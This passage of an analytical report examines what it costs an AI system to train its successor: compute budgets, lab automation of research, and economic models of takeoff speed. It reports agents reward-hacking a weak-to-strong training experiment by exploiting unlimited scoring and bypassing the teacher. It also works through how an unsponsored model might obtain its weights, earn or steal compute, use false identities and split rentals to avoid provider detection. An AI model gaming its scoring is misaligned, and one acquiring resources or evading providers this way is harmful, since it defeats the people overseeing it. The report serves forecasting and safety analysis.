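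The shares are uncertain. The Chinese companies published their R&D spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the training runs. Leaving out the Hailuo video models, for instance, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. The OpenAI figure comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research cost was spread over several years, and Epoch AI counted it as $2 billion of spending in 2024. Experiments also use processors less efficiently than a long final run does, so the final runs' share of the actual FLOP was probably higher than their share of the spending.

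Some of the spending goes to jobs that never finish. The ten agents in RSI Arena started 5,391 jobs in the first stage, of which 73 percent finished. The scheduler interrupted 12 percent to make room for other work, the agents cancelled 8 percent, and 6 percent failed. One of Kimi K3's jobs, which needed eight processors, waited almost 31 hours in the queue, and the agent's next five jobs of that size ran out of memory. Waiting costs nothing on a shared cluster, but anyone who rents processors by the hour also pays for the hours they sit idle.

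Testing also uses a lot of compute. The RSI Arena study used about 13,000 GPU-hours, of which the agents used 9,800. The other quarter went to trial runs, benchmarks and serving the finished models to voters. The data cost the agents almost nothing, because they used free public collections and had models write the rest. A frontier developer can't rely on free data as much, and also pays specialists to write and grade examples.

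For small training jobs, running the agent can cost as much as the training itself. In PostTrainBench, a full set of 28 tasks needs up to $840 of GPU time, and running Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent cost another $600 to $750. Astra's model calls in RSI Arena cost $288. Grok 4.7 had to stop after 102 hours, with 698 GPU-hours unused, because it had spent its $300 allowance on model calls.

With a large model, by contrast, the labor saved is worth little compared with the cost of compute. Jason Liu estimated that Sol saved four person-weeks on Luna. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an illustrative figure, that time is worth about $77,000, which would buy less than 40,000 processor-hours at $2 each. Handing such a task to an AI saves valuable time but barely changes the cost of a run of 69 million processor-hours. Running fewer experiments could save much more. If an agent needed half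 as many to find an equally good recipe, the saving would be more than $2 billion, based on OpenAI's 2024 figures.

A developer who already knows the recipe can also skip most of the experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share looks more like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. The same reasoning applies to an AI system inside a laboratory, because an agent with access to the records of old runs starts with knowledge that cost the company billions of dollars.

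### Cheaper capabilities and bigger budgets

The price of reaching a particular level of ability falls every year, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. To measure how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single numerical scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a model costs *P* today, one of equal ability would then cost

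*P* / 6ᵗ

after *t* years, even if the price of processors stayed the same. The $139 million run would cost $23 million after one year, $3.9 million after two and about $640,000 after three.

A small developer may not get the full savings from new training methods, because many of them save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. In that example, switching to mixture-of-experts would cut the compute needed by three quarters in the larger run but by only about 9% in the smaller one. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a small developer may not know about them.

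Some of the improvement comes from better post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o, which took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the extra training added between 1 and 30 percent. By the formulas above, the total cost would be $14 million to $90 million, well below the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is approximate, but pretraining compute was clearly a poor guide to which model was better.

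Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in AI to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 to 80 percent, with the rest coming from larger runs and better data. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and the spending on experiments explains why. Epoch AI notes that researchers often need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. Many of the savings in the final run therefore come from expensive earlier runs.

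Total budgets have grown very fast over the same period. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

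Budgets rise while costs fall because developers use the savings to build better models. If a company triples the compute in its final training run in a year when algorithms become six times as efficient, its new model gets the equivalent of 18 times as much compute as the old one. A company can also shrink the final run while it spends more on research. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

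In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries about proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If record-setting models need under 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster too small to attract attention might soon be enough to train one. Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. In Nesov's example, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later methods cut that to a third, copying its abilities would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is beyond almost any private individual. These numbers are guesses, and the sixfold trend would soon lower the compute required.

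### Who could pay

An AI system that works inside a laboratory draws on a compute quota instead of paying for its runs. Each run takes processors away from other work, such as serving customers or testing another team's ideas. For small jobs this effect is negligible. One percent of a cluster of 25,000 processors is enough for 600 ten-hour runs a day, each as large as a PostTrainBench task.

In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic was spending about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Assuming half of that went to R&D, AI-driven work used about $46 million that week. Three weeks of spending at that rate would pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so money is not the main obstacle to training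 a successor in this setting. But training one would still take thousands of processors away from other work for months, which limits how often even a rich company can do it.

A customer with open weights can afford everything up to the gap in the table. A hobbyist can train an adapter, and a university group or small company can pay for full post-training of a small model. They can afford this because the base model is free to download. Pretraining a model that uses 3 billion weights per token on, say, 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and costs about $500,000 at $2 an hour, not counting experiments.

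The first problem in training larger open models is memory. Full training takes 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s, before it processes any examples. Renting those costs $12,000 to $14,400 a day. Training an adapter is much cheaper because the program can store each frozen weight in two bytes or fewer, so 25 to 30 H100s might be enough. A customer with a few thousand dollars could therefore adapt a very large open model but not retrain it fully.

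A model with no sponsor would have to find its own money and hardware. To improve itself, it would need a copy of its own weights, which a closed model normally can't access, and a server to keep that copy running. A server with eight H100s can hold a model of 500 billion weights at one byte each, and costs $576 a day at $3 per processor-hour. The model would have to earn that much each day, or steal the equivalent computing time, before it could pay for any training.

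Suppose the model saved $1,000 a day from online work after paying rent. It could pay for an adapter from the first day's savings, and after 12 days it could match Athanor's budget. Saving $139 million would take 380 years. But if the cost of a given ability really fell sixfold each year, the model could afford the equivalent of today's $139 million run in a little under three years. Almost all of that change comes from the falling price. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes free access to every new method and no failed experiments. The abilities the model bought would also be three years behind the frontier.

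Besides money, an AI system would need a person or a company to open accounts for it, or a false identity, because it can't sign a contract in its own name. Cloud providers limit how many processors a new customer can rent, and they can close accounts that look suspicious. The leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so there is plenty of hardware elsewhere. But developers and cloud companies usually negotiate the largest rentals directly, and 25,000 H100s with their cooling draw roughly 35 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

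The model could try to combine many small rentals instead, but in ordinary training, processors working on the same model have to exchange results at every step. For a model with 8 billion weights, one exchange can involve 16 gigabytes. That takes about a second and a half at 11 gigabytes a second, the speed Kimi K3 measured between processors in the RSI Arena cluster, and more than two minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. Even the cluster's speed was slow enough that Kimi K3 changed how it trained. Researchers have developed methods that exchange results less often, which makes scattered training practical for some models. If a run were spread over hundreds of accounts, though, providers would have a chance to notice it at each one.

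## The people training needs, and how much of their work AI does

A developer with $139 million and 25,000 processors still needs people who know how to run a frontier training job. Their work covers seven areas, though in a small company one person may handle several.

| Area | Main work | What people mostly learn on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting, filtering and mixing text, and commissioning new examples | Which sources look clean but make a model worse |
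| Infrastructure | Keeping thousands of processors working as one machine | Which processors give wrong results without crashing |
| Pretraining | Choosing the network's design and settings, and running the largest job | Which results from small models will hold for large ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Building practice tasks and the programs that score them | How a model is likely to cheat a particular scoring program |
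| Evaluation | Designing tests and running them on checkpoints | Which differences in score are only noise |
| Safety | Testing for dangerous abilities and training the model to behave well | Which odd behaviour is a sign of something worse |
| Direction | Dividing up compute, and deciding what to scale up or release | Which promising result deserves a large run |

Technical reports usually list their contributors, which gives a rough idea of how many people it takes to train a model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 names about 280, some of them under the heading "training run babysitting". DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, names about 200, including data annotators and business staff. Meta named more than 500 for Llama 3 in 2024, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. Companies count contributors differently, and Google's list covers a whole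 family of models. DeepSeek's 200 is probably closer to the number a competitive model needs.

Much of what these people know never appears in a report. A paper describes the recipe that worked, but seldom the ones that failed or why they were abandoned. Meta made an exception in 2022, when it published the logbook from training OPT, a model with 175 billion weights. In about two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they also had to deal with sudden spikes in the loss. Experienced engineers can tell from the shape of the loss curve whether to wait or step in, but they might struggle to write down the rule they use.

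New staff usually pick up this kind of knowledge by asking colleagues, and they now ask less. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. Evidently, an agent can acquire some of this know-how by reading the code and logs and trying fixes until one works. Learning which small results will hold in a large run is harder to do that way, because each attempt is expensive.

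### Writing code and fixing faults

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. So far they have been right. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

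The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The eightfold figure is also approximate, since Anthropic gives the same figure relative to the average for 2021 to 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

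All this code needs checking, and human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's staff don't entirely agree about the quality of the code Claude writes, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

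Claude has also improved at open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Its success rate on these reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

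The 76 percent depends on a separate Claude model's judgement of whether each session succeeded. A session counts only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. OpenAI counts tasks as successful even when people had to step in. Over six months, that happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

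### Experiments with a fixed goal

At every release, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. This is a simple kind of research, in which Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

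The size of these speedups depends on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52x speedup as a gain in real training. The 4x figure is also not the limit of what a person could do with more time. The rise from 3x to 52x is more informative, because every model started with the same code.

A project from April 2026 gave Claude more freedom. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a much weaker one, which researchers study as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Its score was the share of the performance gap it recovered:

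gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling was 80, a student that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97 percent. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

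The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people on eight-hour days would have worked about 112. The people were also adjusting known methods, whereas the agents could devise their own and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Unlimited scoring rewards luck as well as skill, and some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points. Others found ways to avoid solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected.

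The results carried over only in part. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on maths and 47 percent on coding. Another method did well on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The idea had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the small experiment, but here it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's own judgements was too crude. One trial isn't enough to tell whether they are right, but agents that search hard for whatever works on two small models may well find something that works only on those two.

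People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, as Athanor's agents had, and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a set procedure. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests for deception, flattery and other alignment failures.

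### Choosing the next experiment

Research also involves many small decisions about what to try next. To test how well models make them, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, for instance by pursuing the wrong explanation for a crash. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It picked the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

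Since Anthropic had picked moments when the person did badly, 64 percent does not mean that the model has better judgement. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose a share *p* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong. The judge would then prefer the model with a frequency of roughly

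0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 68 percent, and it is 24 percent for a researcher who goes wrong one time in ten. Mythos Preview could still be useful as a second opinion, but nobody knows at the time which decisions are detours. The control set also suggests that the judge did not always choose the AI's answer.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested decisions of this kind over whole projects. It used eight new AI research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A model acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then carries out the experiment on one H100 and reports the result. Because every researcher has the same coding agent, differences in the final scores should come from which experiments the researcher chooses and what it concludes from them.

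Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had the same coder and the same 40 H100-hours, and the coder did not know whether it was working for a person or a model. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

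for the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. A run with Opus 5.5 also cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. With only eight problems, the multiplier is uncertain, and its 95 percent range runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every 3 months since. But the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because a project usually gains a lot in its first hours and little in its last. A slightly better researcher can therefore pass the expert's final score many hours early and still finish only a little ahead. The 3-month trend is a better guide to how much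 compute AI can save in reaching a known level than to how far beyond that level it can go.

The models succeeded mostly by tuning known recipes or combining published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs did either. The human experts didn't invent anything either. They combined published methods in 72 percent of their submissions, tuned existing recipes in 20 percent and substantially changed a published component in the other 8 percent. A project of 40 H100-hours may be too small to need an invention or leave time for one.

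People were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest experts began by repeating the same run to see how much the score varied, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Models also did worse when they weren't told how the scoring worked, a condition closer to ordinary research. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 without the scoring rule, although the experts it was measured against had known the rule. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

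### What Anthropic means by "leads"

To combine tasks as different as fixing a cluster and planning a project, somebody has to list them and rate how far AI does each one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, named after the American government's database of occupations. It has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5:

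| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works alone, with little or no human involvement |

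Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated on more than 90 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Claude did none of this work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

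ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. So the 26 percent includes work in which a person chose the goal, corrected the agent along the way and approved the result. The figure does not mean that Anthropic needs 26 percent fewer people or moves 26 percent faster. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and the line between collaborating and leading depends on what counts as close direction. Even so, the rise from 1 percent is large enough to matter if Anthropic applied the scale the same way in both months.

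METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

OpenAI uses job titles to describe its progress. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

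The qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" mean that people still do a lot of the work. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Use of agents grew for every kind of research work between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is weak evidence on its own that people still do the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

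### Does choosing the problem matter most?

Researchers often call the ability to make good open-ended decisions "research taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste (picking the right problem) and tactical taste (finding a good way to approach it). Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal are good evidence of tactical taste. There is less evidence on strategic taste, and it is less favourable to AI.

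*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while the researchers would agree with each other on an estimated 77 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and with so few pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five points, so Fable 5 was at best modestly better than guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed.

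Anthropic raises an objection to its own evidence. If picking problems matters most, then AI that does everything else is a capable assistant but could not drive progress by itself. Anthropic answers that the field rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if it never develops good taste in problems, each person could direct far more of that work than before. Anthropic adds that models may eventually acquire taste too, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

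The TasteVal experts' work supports part of this answer, since they also mainly combined other people's published methods. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. If Anthropic is right about how AI advances, many minor improvements could still add up to rapid progress. AI can speed up research without choosing the problems.

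To build its successor alone, an AI has to choose what to work on, and even incremental research involves many such choices. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas. This is plausible when an agent costs $22 an hour and a program can score the result. It is much less plausible for a $139 million training run, because even a rich company can afford to scale up only a few ideas.

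When code takes less work to write, there are more candidates for a large training run, and choosing among them gets harder. Anthropic's staff already come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. People still make this choice at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It comes up rarely and the results take months to arrive, so there are few examples for a model to learn from.

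## When self-training would speed up and when it would slow down

The classic arguments about takeoff often pictured a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own program. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a takeoff that would last weeks or hours, not years or decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked, in economic terms, how large a return a mind gets from investing its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. A programmer can edit a program and restart it within minutes, so in this picture the difficulty of the ideas is almost the only limit on the machine's progress.

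Neural networks are harder to change, because nobody knows how to write their weights by hand. An AI with a better idea for its successor has to test the idea in experiments, find thousands of free processors and then wait weeks or months for the training run.

Two well-known replies to Yudkowsky don't depend on these details. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that growth could become extremely fast and suggested in 2008 that the world economy might one day double in a week to a month. But he doubted that a single system could get far ahead of all the others, because he thought intelligence consists of many separate skills and tools that improve in many places, and that projects copy and buy them from each other. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI that is very good at improving AI will come after one that is fairly good at it, so the effects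 will build up over years. He still expected a dramatic change, since he defined "slow takeoff" to mean that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

Events up to 2026 fit Christiano's picture of gradual build-up fairly well, since AI took over more of the research with each generation of models. They don't show whether progress will keep speeding up, which depends on whether AI adds research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find.

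### A simple model of the loop

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed set of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *K* be cumulative research effort, which is all the research that people and machines have done so far. The simplest model connects them with one number, the returns to research:

*A* = *K*ʳ

Each time cumulative research *K* doubles, software efficiency *A* doubles *r* times. Doubling all past research makes software four times as efficient if *r* = 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if *r* = 0.5.

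Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. *K* then grows at a rate proportional to *A*. To double *A*, the AI researchers have to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But there are also twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

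| *r* | Extra research needed for each new doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Time to become 16 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 15 months |
| 1 | 2 times the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times the last | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 7.5 years |

With *r* = 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Real software would reach some limit first. With *r* = 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, and with *r* = 0.5, progress continues but keeps slowing.

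Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the explosive one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate in calendar time even as improvements take more and more work. Economists have found that research effort is rising and research productivity is falling across many industries. Companies in those industries have to hire more people to keep up, but in the AI loop the research itself supplies the extra researchers.

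Software efficiency can still make a large jump at the start when *r* is below 1. Suppose the switch to AI researchers multiplies research effort by ten, so that a doubling that would have taken people five years takes six months. With *r* = 0.5, software would become four times as efficient within 18 months. The next doubling would take two years.

### Estimates of *r*

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that the returns to software research may be high enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data speed up progress without more chips. Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a rough central estimate that software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. In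 the model above, the pace doubles after *r*/(*r* − 1) software doublings, so five doublings correspond to *r* = 1.25. If the first doubling takes six months, the next five take about 5.2, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3 months. Forethought adds that the true number could be as low as two (*r* = 2) or higher than ten (*r* below about 1.1).

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress, which comes from software and chips together, so software alone would have to make up for the missing contribution from chips. The forecast isn't independent support for Eth and Davidson's argument, because Davidson and Houlden say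 that both papers rely heavily on estimates from one 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured *r* in two ways. When they used the number of published papers as the measure of research effort, their central estimates came out above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with very wide ranges. They also used OpenAI's own figures after the release of ChatGPT. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, then

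*r* ≈ ln 3 / (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95

This is just below the threshold, but the numerator, the rate of algorithmic progress, is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, depending partly on whether post-training counts. The sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would raise *r* to about 1.6, and a tenfold rate would raise it to 2. The same staff and spending figures are therefore compatible with either a loop that slows down or one that speeds up. Kaplan's disclosure that Claude models used less compute than outsiders had assumed favours the higher rates, because it means that algorithms contributed more to the models' performance.

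The measures of research effort are no better. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. That work is left out if we count only language papers, and counting only OpenAI's staff excludes what the company learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise *r*, since research effort grew more slowly there than at the companies.

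Another problem is that most models of the loop treat gains in software efficiency only as more copies of an AI researcher, when better software can also make each copy smarter. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. If intelligence matters far more than the number of copies, the true *r* could be much higher than the estimates. But intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

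### When research also needs chips

The number of AI researchers can grow quickly on a fixed set of chips, but this doesn't add chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If 1 percent more labour therefore raises research output by only a third of a percent, the loop depends on *r*/3 instead of *r*. An explosion would then require *r* above 3, and none of their central estimates is that high.

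That calculation assumes one particular trade-off between labour and compute. Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that wants the cheapest mix will use more compute for each worker, and *σ* is the percentage by which it raises that ratio. A high *σ* means that careful thinking can replace experiments, for instance by finding a small test that gives the same information as a large one. The usual formula for research output is

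*F* = [*γE*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *E* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the labour of people and AIs, and *γ* is the weight on compute. (At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *F* = *E*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).) The table shows what happens if *γ* is one half and the laboratory adds AI researchers without adding chips:

| *σ* | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
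|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |

When *σ* is below 1, adding researchers can raise output only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion is still *r* > 1 if *σ* is above 1, but that if *σ* is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human staff could produce one. They consider that fairly implausible.

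They then tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. For 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, they compared research compute per employee with wages and the price of compute. They got *σ* = 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

But a researcher at a frontier company may need experiments close to the size of the latest model, and that size keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and estimated *σ* = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

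The two estimates differ because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of a calculation fell sharply compared with wages, and companies moved their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a good substitute for people. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still moved their spending towards compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

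Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most years, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. But adjusting for the size of the latest model completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

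The TasteVal results suggest that better researchers can partly substitute for compute, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the compute. But those experiments were small, and they don't show whether a better researcher can skip the large test of whether an idea still works in a frontier model.

### How close the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know *σ* by asking how much one generation of models helps to build the next. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. This is a weaker condition than an explosion in the mathematical sense, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The loop is self-sustaining when

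return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

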